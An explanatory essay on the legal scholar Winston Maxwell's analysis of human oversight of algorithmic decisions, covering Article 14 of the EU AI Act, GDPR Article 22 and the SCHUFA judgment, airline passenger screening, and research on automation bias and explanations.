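# Winston Maxwell on human oversight of AI systems and its legal design

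## Maxwell's work and what EU law asks of human overseers

Human oversight is the EU AI Act's term for the work of people who monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. In a typical case, a bank's software scores a loan application and staff look at the score before the bank decides. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, noted that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against problems such as algorithmic bias and misclassification. The law professor Winston Maxwell studies whether the people involved improve anything. Maxwell (2023) began *Le contrôle humain des systèmes algorithmiques*, a lecture on AI and finance, by asking how to make sure that the human adds value and does not take it away.

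Maxwell came to the subject from legal practice. According to his profile at Télécom Paris, the engineering school where he now directs law and technology studies, he has a law degree from Cornell, practised as an attorney of the New York and Paris Bars and was a partner at the international law firm Hogan Lovells. In *Introducing Winston Maxwell* (2022), an interview with the Brussels think tank CERRE, he said that he had spent much of his career on telecoms regulation and data protection, and that his academic work now dealt with AI and human rights. At Télécom Paris he coordinates Operational AI Ethics, an interdisciplinary programme on concrete uses of AI such as credit scoring, facial recognition and the detection of money laundering. He also works on technical standards for trustworthy AI in a working group of the committee JTC21. His texts on human oversight start with a January 2022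 talk to France's national human rights commission on how to make human control effective. Later that year he produced his main work on the subject, a habilitation thesis (the French qualification for supervising doctoral research) at the University of Paris 1, subtitled as a critical look at the "human in the loop" requirement. In March 2023 he gave a lecture, and the same year he published a book chapter on human control as a way of detecting algorithmic errors, with an English counterpart. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (Maxwell and Dumas, 2023) then dealt with the explanations people need to work with AI systems.

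On the programme's website at Télécom Paris, Maxwell writes that humans are not always good decision-makers and that human control "can do more harm than good". He adds that a human decision-maker is sometimes essential for human dignity, even when this doesn't improve the decisions. Holding both views gives a lawyer reason to examine exactly what the legislation requires of the human and for what purpose.

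### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those in certain categories, such as credit scoring and recruitment. It divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its own work.

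Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to the provider. Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A provider therefore cannot supply a system that nobody could supervise and leave oversight to the buyer. The article contains no definition or measure of "effectively", which is a large omission because so much depends on the word.

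The aim stated in paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It mentions in particular the risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so the overseer deals largely with those. Fundamental rights include human dignity, as noted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. The aim is therefore wider than catching wrong answers, though the article does not indicate how an overseer would protect someone's dignity.

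Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must do this before the system goes on the market or into service, when the provider may know little about any particular deployer's caseload or deadlines.

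Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
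- (c) interpret the system's output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 sets a number of reviewers or requires their agreement before the deployer acts. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is wide, since police and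 border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

These requirements describe what a system must allow people to do, but the deployer chooses those people. Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 lets the deployer organise its own staff and resources as it carries out the provider's measures. Paragraph 5 requires it to monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used correctly, it must suspend that use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per reviewer, so a deployer would have to read both limits into the word "support".

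None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws in Annex I. According to the recitals, the delay is partly due to late technical standards. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures that support such understanding. Article 26(2) is therefore the firmer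 legal basis for training overseers.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, already applies, and it approaches human involvement differently. Article 22(1), quoted in full in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

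Human intervention is therefore a remedy after an automated decision, but a human who takes part beforehand can keep the decision outside Article 22, because it no longer rests "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could try to evade the article by having an employee sign off every output without real examination, which critics call rubber-stamping, and then declaring that the article does not apply.

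The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered a version of this problem in case C-634/21, usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called "OQ" in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors behind the score and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

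That court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to give OQ information about the logic involved, which the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender could not give her that information because it did not have it.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. The Court held that SCHUFA engages in automated decision-making when it generates a score on which a lender then "draws strongly", according to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows. It also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice, in which an insufficient score almost always led to refusal.

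A nominal decision-maker at the bank is thus not enough to take the score outside Article 22. But the Court reached that result by treating the scoring itself as the decision, and it set no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. A lender whose staff depart from the score in one case out of five could argue either that it relies strongly on the score or that it does not. The judgment is more useful for identifying sham human involvement than for working out what a genuine human decision at a bank would involve.

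The Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its wider digital reform, but the member states' first compromise draft dropped the proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a comment by the digital rights campaign group EDRi. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on the data protection changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The changes are not yet law.

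### A "chaotic" vocabulary

The terms quoted so far from the legislation, "human oversight", "human intervention" and decisions that are not "solely" automated, are only a sample. One slide of Maxwell's 2023 lecture, headed "un vocabulaire chaotique" (a chaotic vocabulary), lists about a dozen expressions from European texts. In translation, they include human surveillance and verification, human guarantee, individual re-examination by non-automated means, "genuine" human control, effective human control, human examination, mastery by the user, and complete human supervision at all times. The slide also includes human-in-the-loop, where a person checks each output before a decision, and human-on-the-loop, where a person watches a running system and can interrupt it.

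Some of the variety in wording is justified, because the expressions describe different jobs. Re-examining one traveller whom an algorithm has flagged has little in common with supervising a machine continuously, and using a single word for both would be more confusing. Later in the lecture, Maxwell sorts the controls by the stage at which they happen. The variety is a problem when expressions look like synonyms but may not be. "Genuine", "effective" and "meaningful" control could be three standards or one. French adds another difficulty, because *contrôle*, the word in the French phrase for human oversight, can mean a check as well as command over something.

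Once the high-risk rules apply, a bank that scores borrowers with AI will need overseers with the abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act and a person who can intervene when a customer contests a refusal under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. If it wants to stay outside Article 22, it will also need staff who do not rely too heavily on the score. The texts do not settle whether one employee could do all of that. Maxwell had made a similar complaint about risk assessments in the interview with CERRE a year before the lecture. He said the GDPR and the draft AI Act each required one for "high-risk" cases, but with different definitions and procedures, so the two laws operated in "separate silos".

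### Three conditions for effective control

Maxwell sets out three conditions for effective human control. The person must know how the algorithm works and what its limitations are, must reflect on the decision in its context, and must have both the authority and the practical means to intervene in the system and change the decision. He gave the lecture while the AI Act was still a draft, but his conditions can usefully be compared with the final Article 14(4).

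Maxwell's condition on overseers' knowledge is close in wording to Article 14(4)(a), which requires that overseers can understand the system's capacities and limitations. Point (c) goes a little further, requiring that they can also interpret its output. In their report on explainability (the degree to which people can get useful reasons for what a system does), Maxwell and Dumas distinguish "global" explanations of how the whole system works from "local" explanations of a specific output. An overseer can have a global explanation and still not understand a particular score. Read literally, Maxwell's condition covers only the global kind.

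The Act also covers authority and means, but in separate provisions. Points (d) and (e) require that the overseer can override an output or halt the system, and Article 26(2) requires that the overseer has authority within the organisation. An overseer needs both. A clerk may have an override button but know that pressing it will bring a reprimand, or may have full authority but no way to reverse a payment that the software has already sent. Maxwell puts the two requirements in one sentence, whereas the Act leaves the means mostly to the provider and the authority to the deployer.

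Maxwell's conditions and Article 14(4) differ mainly on reflection. Article 14(4) lists what people must be *able* to do. A provider can satisfy it, and a deployer can appoint a trained employee with full powers, without anyone ever thinking about a case. Point (b) comes closest to requiring reflection, but staying aware of a tendency to over-rely on machines is much less than weighing the circumstances of the person whose application is under review. Maxwell's condition concerns what the overseer does, and without it an overseer could meet the other two conditions and still approve the system's outputs without thinking about them.

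His list also has omissions. It is framed around "the decision", so it fits a reviewer of individual cases better than an engineer monitoring for a slow drift in performance, which point (a) expressly covers. The three conditions omit automation bias, although Maxwell treats it later in the lecture as an obstacle to effective control. They do not make anyone responsible for meeting them, as a statute must and as Articles 14 and 26 do, though imperfectly. They also lack the Act's proportionality clause, so read literally they would apply equally to a parole decision and a spam filter, which Maxwell presumably does not intend.

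Motivation is missing from both lists, at least as an explicit requirement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions: causal power over the system, epistemic access (roughly, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Knowledge and power closely match Maxwell's conditions, and self-control partly overlaps with his condition of reflection, since a tired or distracted reviewer cannot reflect. Fitting intentions are an addition. A reviewer may understand the system, think carefully and have the power to intervene, but still approve a bad output because the employer rewards speed.

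Reflection would also be the hardest condition for a regulator to verify. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight, and calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. Within these rules, the SCHUFA judgment comes closest to examining what reviewers actually do, because it depended on how often a poor score led to a refusal. But that figure doesn't show whether staff reflected, since those who think hard about every file and find the score usually right will agree with it nearly as often as those who never open the file.

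## The purposes of human oversight and the stages at which it happens

In a 2023 lecture, Maxwell distinguishes three purposes of human control: detecting errors, making the procedure fair and establishing responsibility. For example, a bank employee who reviews a refused loan application may be looking for a mistake in the score, giving the applicant a hearing or taking responsibility for the refusal. She can do one of these well and the others badly, so we need to know the purpose of her review to judge it.

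### Three purposes

Maxwell's category of errors includes random mistakes, bias, discrimination and the checking of predictive performance. They require different evidence. A person may notice a random mistake, such as a mistyped salary, by reading the one file that contains it. Bias is a tendency to err in the same direction, for instance against applicants from one district. Each refusal can look reasonable alone, so someone has to compare hundreds of cases to see the pattern. Predictive performance is even harder to judge from a single file, because nobody knows whether a score predicted default until the borrowers have had time to repay.

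Fair procedure covers human dignity, being judged by another human, taking part in the decision, "reversibility of roles" and due process. An applicant takes part when she can explain her case to someone with the power to act on it. Reversibility of roles means that whoever judges could one day be on the other side, as when a loan officer, unlike scoring software, might need a loan. None of this depends on the human making better decisions than the machine.

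The responsibility heading includes establishing who is accountable for a decision, justifying it and showing that the organisation complied with the law. It also includes the "responsibility gap", where software causes harm and no person made the choice that led to it. An organisation can close this gap on paper by choosing someone to blame. A signature on a file identifies who is accountable but does not justify the decision. Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, warns that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions they lack the understanding or time to influence. She describes this as setting the human up for failure, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026).

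Fink's own framework distinguishes output-oriented, process-oriented and accountability-oriented roles, which is almost the same division as Maxwell's with different names. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, also give three reasons for oversight, but they list empathy instead of fair procedure. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns of an undiagnosed condition or trouble at home, and extends the deadlines. Empathy improves the decision here because the teacher finds out something the marks did not show. Maxwell's fair procedure is harder to defend, since it is supposed to matter even when the conversation does not change the decision.

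### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Maxwell's three purposes may be too few. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), an American law review article, distinguishes nine roles that a human might play, most of which have a counterpart in his scheme.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Nearest purpose in Maxwell |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors and bias, or adapt an output to the situation | Detecting errors |
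| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system fails | Detecting errors |
| Justificatory | Supply reasons for the decision | Responsibility |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Fair procedure |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Responsibility |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone did something | Fair procedure or responsibility |
| Friction | Slow the process down | None |
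| "Warm body" | Keep a job in human hands | None |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | None |

Friction is useful because it causes delay. If an agency's software is about to stop ten thousand benefit payments, a day's wait for a signature gives people time to object, even if the official who signs never spots a mistake. The "warm body" role mainly protects the reviewer's job. Maxwell can reasonably leave both roles out of an account of what the law should require for people subject to algorithmic decisions.

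Adapting an output to the situation is harder to fit into Maxwell's categories. A score may be right about most people with a certain payment history but still be a poor guide to an applicant who missed payments during an illness that is now over, even if the software made no mistake on the data it had. Maxwell would have to broaden his error heading to cover this case, but his condition that overseers reflect on the context of the decision suggests that he wants them to deal with it.

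Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They chose this definition because most regulators think that way, but they call it misleading because people influence algorithms in many other ways. They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it, as though the strengths of the two would add up. They recommend that lawmakers clarify the human's role and regulate the human and the machine as one system, and they use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". Maxwell similarly advises fitting the form of control to its purpose, but his scheme also covers people who never see an individual case.

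### Five controls and the screening of airline passengers

Maxwell divides human controls into two kinds. *Human–where–in the loop?* (2023), Télécom Paris' report on the event where he gave the lecture, describes them as oversight of the entire algorithm and oversight of a single algorithmic decision, such as a medical diagnosis. Oversight of the algorithm happens at design, in tests and audits, and during live monitoring. Oversight of a single decision happens before the decision or after someone contests it. Maxwell and Dumas use a similar classification for explanations, but they merge design and testing into one stage. They take this classification from Maxwell's book chapter on detecting algorithmic errors.

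The screening of airline passengers involves nearly all of these controls. When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) with details such as the itinerary and means of payment. Under the EU's PNR Directive, national passenger information units run automated checks on these records before people arrive or depart, looking for links to terrorism and serious crime and picking out travellers for further examination. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, challenged the scheme. The CJEU let the Directive stand on the condition that the powers under it stay within what is strictly necessary, according to the press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Much of what the Court required concerns the work of humans.

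At the design stage, before the system screens anyone, people choose the parameters and their weights, and Maxwell holds them responsible for that choice. His slide quotes the Court's requirement that models and criteria be specific and pre-established, and the French data protection law of 1978, which requires mastery of algorithmic processing and of how it changes. For passenger screening, officials must decide in advance what makes a booking suspicious. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that they may not use data that reveal race, religion, political opinions or health, among other things. The databases they check names against must also be non-discriminatory.

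It is debatable how much machine learning the judgment allows. The Court's own summary, which IEU Monitoring reproduces, rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process "without human intervention or review". Maxwell and Dumas read the judgment more broadly, as finding that machine learning cannot give an individualised understanding of why an alert arose and therefore should not be used in anti-terrorism detection at all. The difference matters for a model that engineers train once and then freeze. The summary would seem to allow such a model because it no longer changes itself, but an officer may still be unable to explain why it picked out a traveller. Maxwell and Dumas add that preferring explainable systems may reduce predictive performance, which is a serious drawback in detecting crime.

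Human control at the design stage can prevent some errors, especially the use of discriminatory criteria. It also serves responsibility, because whoever chose the criteria can be asked to defend them. It does little for fair procedure, because travellers take no part in it.

Tests and audits come next and then recur throughout the system's life. Data scientists or auditors do the work, usually without great time pressure, and Maxwell makes them responsible for regularly checking that the model is still relevant and free of bias. He again quotes the Court, which requires checks at regular intervals. According to the judgment, individual review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people identified by the automated processing were false matches. An auditor with thousands of false matches can tell that the criteria are poor and whether they go wrong more often for some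 nationalities, which an officer can't learn from a single case. The figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, because a match counts as false when they reject it, and it leaves out dangerous travellers whom the system never flagged. Audits are the best of the five controls for finding bias and weak prediction, and their records help an organisation show compliance, but they don't give the individual traveller a hearing.

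The last system-level control is human-on-the-loop monitoring, the live supervision that Article 14 of the AI Act also provides for. Maxwell and Dumas compare the operator to a pilot who gets an alert from the autopilot and has very little time to understand what is happening. In passenger screening, the operator might see matches on one route jump from ten a day to four hundred after a database update, and suspend the rule responsible. Monitoring catches sudden breakdowns, but a bias present from the first day looks normal on a dashboard. The operator can be held responsible for failing to stop a visible malfunction, but hardly for any single match, and has no contact with the people concerned.

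Maxwell distinguishes three methods of human-in-the-loop review: a "tribunal" approach, a check using other information, and a check without other information. The PNR Directive requires that every positive match be reviewed individually by non-automated means. The Court added that member states must set objective review criteria for their officers "in a clear and precise manner", according to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment.

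Suppose the system matches a traveller to a wanted man with the same name. An officer who has just the match and the booking can only confirm that the names agree, which the system has already done. If she can also open the police file, she may find that the wanted man is twenty years older and drop the match. A tribunal approach, if the name means what it suggests, would let the traveller respond before she decides. He might resolve the matter quickly, but hearing everyone before landing is hardly practical and would warn the guilty.

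The three variants serve different purposes. When the officer has no other information, review mostly puts an officer's name on the file and offers a chance of catching an obvious error. With other information, she can realistically detect errors, and a hearing adds procedural fairness. Maxwell and Dumas stress that the officer must also understand the reasons for an alert, or she cannot recognise a false or discriminatory one. Even a well-informed officer reviews only the people the system has flagged, so she can release the innocent but cannot find a suspect it missed.

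Review after a contest starts when the person affected challenges the decision. A complaints officer, regulator or judge then looks at what happened, with more time than the original officer had before the decision. Maxwell's slide cites the GDPR's right to express one's point of view and the draft directive on platform work, which would let workers clarify the "facts, circumstances and reasons" behind a decision. The Court wrote that air passengers must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. According to the commentary on the judgment, this appears to require notifying people of positive matches.

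This is the only control that can serve all three purposes well. The traveller takes part, someone must justify the decision, and the traveller may supply facts that no database holds. But it works only if the traveller knows there is something to contest, and the EDPS points out that people are not always aware of automated decision-making about them. It will also rarely reveal errors in people's favour, since they have no reason to complain about those.

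### A reviewer who adds no accuracy

If a reviewer's job is to detect errors and tests show that she introduces as many as she removes, the organisation should give the job to someone else or abolish it. But Maxwell thinks that dignity sometimes requires a human reviewer anyway. On the Télécom Paris website he also appeals to what the American legal scholar Robert Summers called "process values", the qualities that make a procedure good apart from its results.

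The argument starts from the observation that a procedure can wrong someone even when its result is correct. A court that convicted a guilty man without letting him speak would reach the right verdict but still treat him badly, because he was also owed a hearing from someone able to understand what the verdict meant for him. Software cannot give him that, however well it predicts, so replacing the judge would deprive him of it even if the number of wrong verdicts stayed the same. The programme's website similarly describes explanations as a way of showing respect for the recipient's humanity and vulnerability. Fink reaches a similar view on more practical grounds. She thinks people are not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can provide the "ear" to which those affected are entitled.

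This is fairly persuasive when the reviewer makes no difference to accuracy, because keeping her takes only time and money. It is much harder to accept when she makes the decisions worse, which can happen. At the event where Maxwell spoke, Thomas Baudel of IBM reported that human intervention degraded the results of algorithms whose performance was above 80%. Suppose a lender's software wrongly turns down 5 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, and that the number rises to 8 when an officer reviews the cases. All 100 now have a human decision-maker, and 3 of them lose a loan because of it. A wrong refusal is also a failure to treat someone as they deserve, and it would be strange to tell those three, who might well have chosen the machine, that the mistake was made out of respect for them.

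Maxwell could point out that he wrote "sometimes". He can give up the human reviewer for a blocked card payment and insist on one for a prison sentence, where being heard matters more. That is sensible, but he would need a rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and there is none in the short statement on the website. He could also question what "worse" means. A lender can check later whether a borrower repaid, but nobody can check in the same way which parent should have custody of a child. Where no independent right answer exists, the objection that the human lowers accuracy is much weaker.

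Maxwell's best reply comes from his own list of controls. The lender could let the software make the first decision and offer a hearing to anyone who contests it. If 10 of the 100 applicants do, an unreliable officer can spoil at most those 10 decisions, and she also hears information from the applicants that the software didn't have. The hearing is meaningful only if she can change the outcome, so some accuracy may still be lost, but only in the cases of people who asked for a human to decide.

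The same reasoning does little to justify the officer's check of passenger matches. She works before the traveller lands and never speaks to him, and he may not know that a match exists. Even if it matters that a human decided, he can neither see nor use that benefit, so it is a weak reason to accept more mistaken stops. Her review therefore has to be justified by the false matches it removes.

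## Why human reviewers miss errors

In his 2023 lecture, Maxwell lists six obstacles to effective control by human reviewers, such as officers who check passenger matches: access to additional information, the performance paradox, automation bias, responsibility bias, confusion of tasks, and explainability, which he calls double-edged. His slide does little more than name them, so most of the evidence on how they work comes from experiments and other writers.

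### What the reviewer knows

As with the passenger matches, a reviewer who has no information of her own can do little except repeat the software's work, probably less consistently. According to Télécom Paris, IBM's Thomas Baudel said that humans can search for outside information and change the criteria for a decision.

Reviewers who work only from a file and a score can do worse than the software. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority CNIL, describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, and a colleague. The experiment imitated COMPAS, a tool American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants read a description of each person, saw a risk score and gave their own estimate. Their decisions were worse than the algorithm's, and they could not judge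 how well they or the algorithm were doing. They were also biased against certain profiles, which amplified the algorithm's bias. Participants could not question the defendants, so the experiment shows little about what a hearing would add.

### The performance paradox

An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts well, but the algorithm's good record can make the people who check it less critical. Maxwell calls this the performance paradox. A reviewer who has seen two hundred correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

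Good software is also harder to improve because a reviewer has few errors to correct and many correct decisions to overturn by mistake. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, which removes 20, but wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5. Her review raises the total to 58.5 errors, whereas approving every decision unread would have left it at 50.

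To break even, the reviewer can wrongly overturn at most about 2.1% of the correct decisions (20 divided by 950). In general, if the system's error rate is *e* and she corrects a share *c* of the errors, the break-even rate is *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*). If she corrects 40% of errors, her limit is 10% for a system that is right 80% of the time, but only 0.4% for one that is right 99% of the time. She therefore improves accuracy only if most of the decisions she overturns were wrong. In the example, she overturned 48.5 decisions, 20 of which were wrong.

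This arithmetic helps to explain IBM's finding that human intervention does harm when an algorithm's performance is above 80%. According to Télécom Paris, IBM also found that an algorithm below 70% was not worth using. Between those two levels, a person and an algorithm presumably do best together. This range will vary by task because it depends on how many errors the reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

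Human review can help a great deal when software is often wrong. If five in six matches are false, 1,000 airline passenger matches would include about 833 false ones and 167 correct ones. An officer who spotted only 40% of the false matches would remove 333 errors, more than she could add even by dropping every correct match. But missing a real suspect is much worse than questioning an innocent traveller, so counting errors isn't enough to judge whether the review is worthwhile.

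### Automation bias

Maxwell's slide lists three factors under automation bias: complacency and boredom, cognitive limits, and time pressure. A complacent reviewer checks less because past checks rarely found problems, and a bored one reads the file without taking it in. Cognitive limits matter because weighing twenty facts about an applicant is much harder than accepting a score. Time pressure makes accepting the score more tempting. Barot cites research in which very short deliberation led people to follow the algorithm's suggestions closely.

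The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on decision aids describes two kinds of mistakes. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong recommendation.

Psychiatrists made commission errors in a 2021 experiment that Barot reports. They chose treatments for fictitious patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine learning system. Overall, they performed almost equally well with or without a recommendation, and in both cases worse than the system alone. When the recommendation was wrong, meaning that it differed from the view of an expert panel, they did worse than those who had received none, because it led some of them away from choices they would otherwise have got right.

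It is less clear that people defer to advice because it comes from a machine. In another 2021 study in Barot's review, doctors made diagnoses after reading advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human, though humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. This may simply be because they saw the advice before forming their own view. If so, a second human opinion could mislead a reviewer in the same way, and warning her about machines would not help much.

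People can also trust algorithms too little. Barot describes a 2015 study in which participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even though the humans made up to twice as many errors. American judges differ in how far they follow decision aids, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that researchers have used this to explain why the tools changed incarceration less than expected. A reviewer who trusts an algorithm too much corrects a smaller share of its errors, while one who trusts it too little overturns a larger share of its correct decisions. The psychiatrists who knew machine learning systems better followed the recommendations less often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong, so they were no better at spotting errors.

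### Blame and unclear tasks

Barot suggests how responsibility bias, which is on Maxwell's list, might work. Being responsible for a decision is a burden, and if people regard the algorithm as responsible, a reviewer can avoid that burden by agreeing with it. For example, a bank employee who grants a loan against the algorithm's score will have to explain herself if the borrower defaults, but nobody will find out if she follows the score and turns away someone who would have repaid.

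The financial advice experiment in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) found behaviour that fits this account. When a change in how participants received the advice let them leave the decision to the advisor, adoption among those who had seen explanations jumped to an average of 95%, and later to 97%. The paper's interpretation is that participants could now transfer responsibility and avoid deciding for themselves, although some may just have liked the convenience.

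Confusion of tasks, in Maxwell's account, probably means that people don't know which part of the work is theirs, since he recommends separating the tasks of human and machine and those of different teams. Suppose a bank tells an employee to "check" refused applications. She could verify the figures, look for unusual circumstances or ask whether the model treats some group unfairly. If she assumes that the data scientists test for bias, and they assume that she will notice it, nobody looks for it. Lawmakers risk this confusion when they fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap" and add a person without defining the job.

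These obstacles can lead even a conscientious employee to confirm the software's decisions without checking them. For example, she might have 120 refused applications to review in an eight-hour day, or four minutes for each, and see only the file and the score. In her first month she examines everything and finds that the software is nearly always right. To overturn a refusal she must write a justification and get her manager's signature, but confirming it takes one click. By the third month she reads only the files that look odd, and by the sixth she hardly reads any. She never decides to neglect her job, but agreeing is quicker and safer each time, and it is usually correct.

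### Explanations that help or mislead

An explanation should help a reviewer, because a faulty reason is easier to recognise than a wrong score. If a low score is due to a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, an explanation that mentions the debt may expose the mistake. But explanations can also reassure people who don't examine them. Maxwell and Dumas point out that there is always a trade-off between making an explanation easy to understand and making it accurate and complete. This trade-off matters most to a reviewer with little time.

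In 2022, Maxwell, Astrid Bertrand (then a doctoral student at Télécom Paris) and two colleagues reviewed 37 papers, drawn from a set of 285, on cognitive biases and explainable AI. Their review, *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, found that explanations can reduce some biases and make others worse. Biases also affect how researchers design explanations and can distort the user studies that evaluate them. For example, researchers who ask people whether they feel they understand a system could mistake an illusion of understanding for a success.

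The team then tested explanations in a setting where French law requires them. Sellers of life insurance, which in France is largely a savings product, must explain why a contract suits the customer. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, studied whether such explanations help customers decide. They built Robex, a simplified robo-advisor (an automated investment adviser) that applied fixed rules to answers about matters such as age, goals and risk aversion.

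Bertrand (2023) describes the experiment's design in *Quel degré de contrôle*, her talk at the same event as Maxwell's. The researchers divided 256 paid participants into eight groups of 32. Four groups received a correct recommendation and four an incorrect one. Within each set of four, one group got no explanation, one a fixed chart, one a chart they could change and one a conversational explanation. All eight groups received definitions and descriptions of the product, so the experiment tested the effect of giving reasons, not basic information. Participants then said whether the proposal seemed to suit them and answered test questions, for instance on how risky it was.

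Explanations did not improve participants' understanding or help them accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Participants who received an incorrect proposal understood it less well but did not necessarily reject it. Conversational explanations increased trust in the recommendations, sometimes to the user's detriment. Bertrand suggests this may be because the format is familiar or because people tend to treat the adviser as a person. With 32 people in each group, the study could have missed modest benefits, but a law that requires explanations to protect customers needs better support than these results provide.

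Explanations also affect what people do after they see an error. In the 2021 experiment on financial advice, adoption fell by 41% after the algorithm made a mistake among participants who had received no explanation. It fell by 16% and 21% with the two more elaborate kinds of explanation. Continuing to use the algorithm is sensible if the mistake was a one-off, but unwise if it was the first sign of a fault.

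In a larger and more recent test, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) found no such effect on acceptance. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* reports their randomised trial, which covered 4,645 savings contracts with real clients of a leading French robo-advisor. For 2,291 contracts, the client saw a chart of the factors behind the recommended level of risk, with a comparison to typical clients at that level. For the other 2,354, the client saw only the recommendation. The two groups accepted it at statistically indistinguishable rates. Clients on phones accepted it more often than those on desktop computers, and first-time users more often than returning users. The researchers did not assign devices at random, so they can't say that the device was the cause. The trial measured whether clients accepted the advice, not whether it was good, so it doesn't show whether explanations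 helped anyone catch a mistake.

In all three experiments, people made financial choices for themselves, so the results are limited evidence of how a trained employee would review strangers' files. That employee knows more but has a caseload and less at stake. Professional experience may not be enough, since supervisors whom Bertrand consulted thought the tools were already too complex even for the intermediaries who sell insurance.

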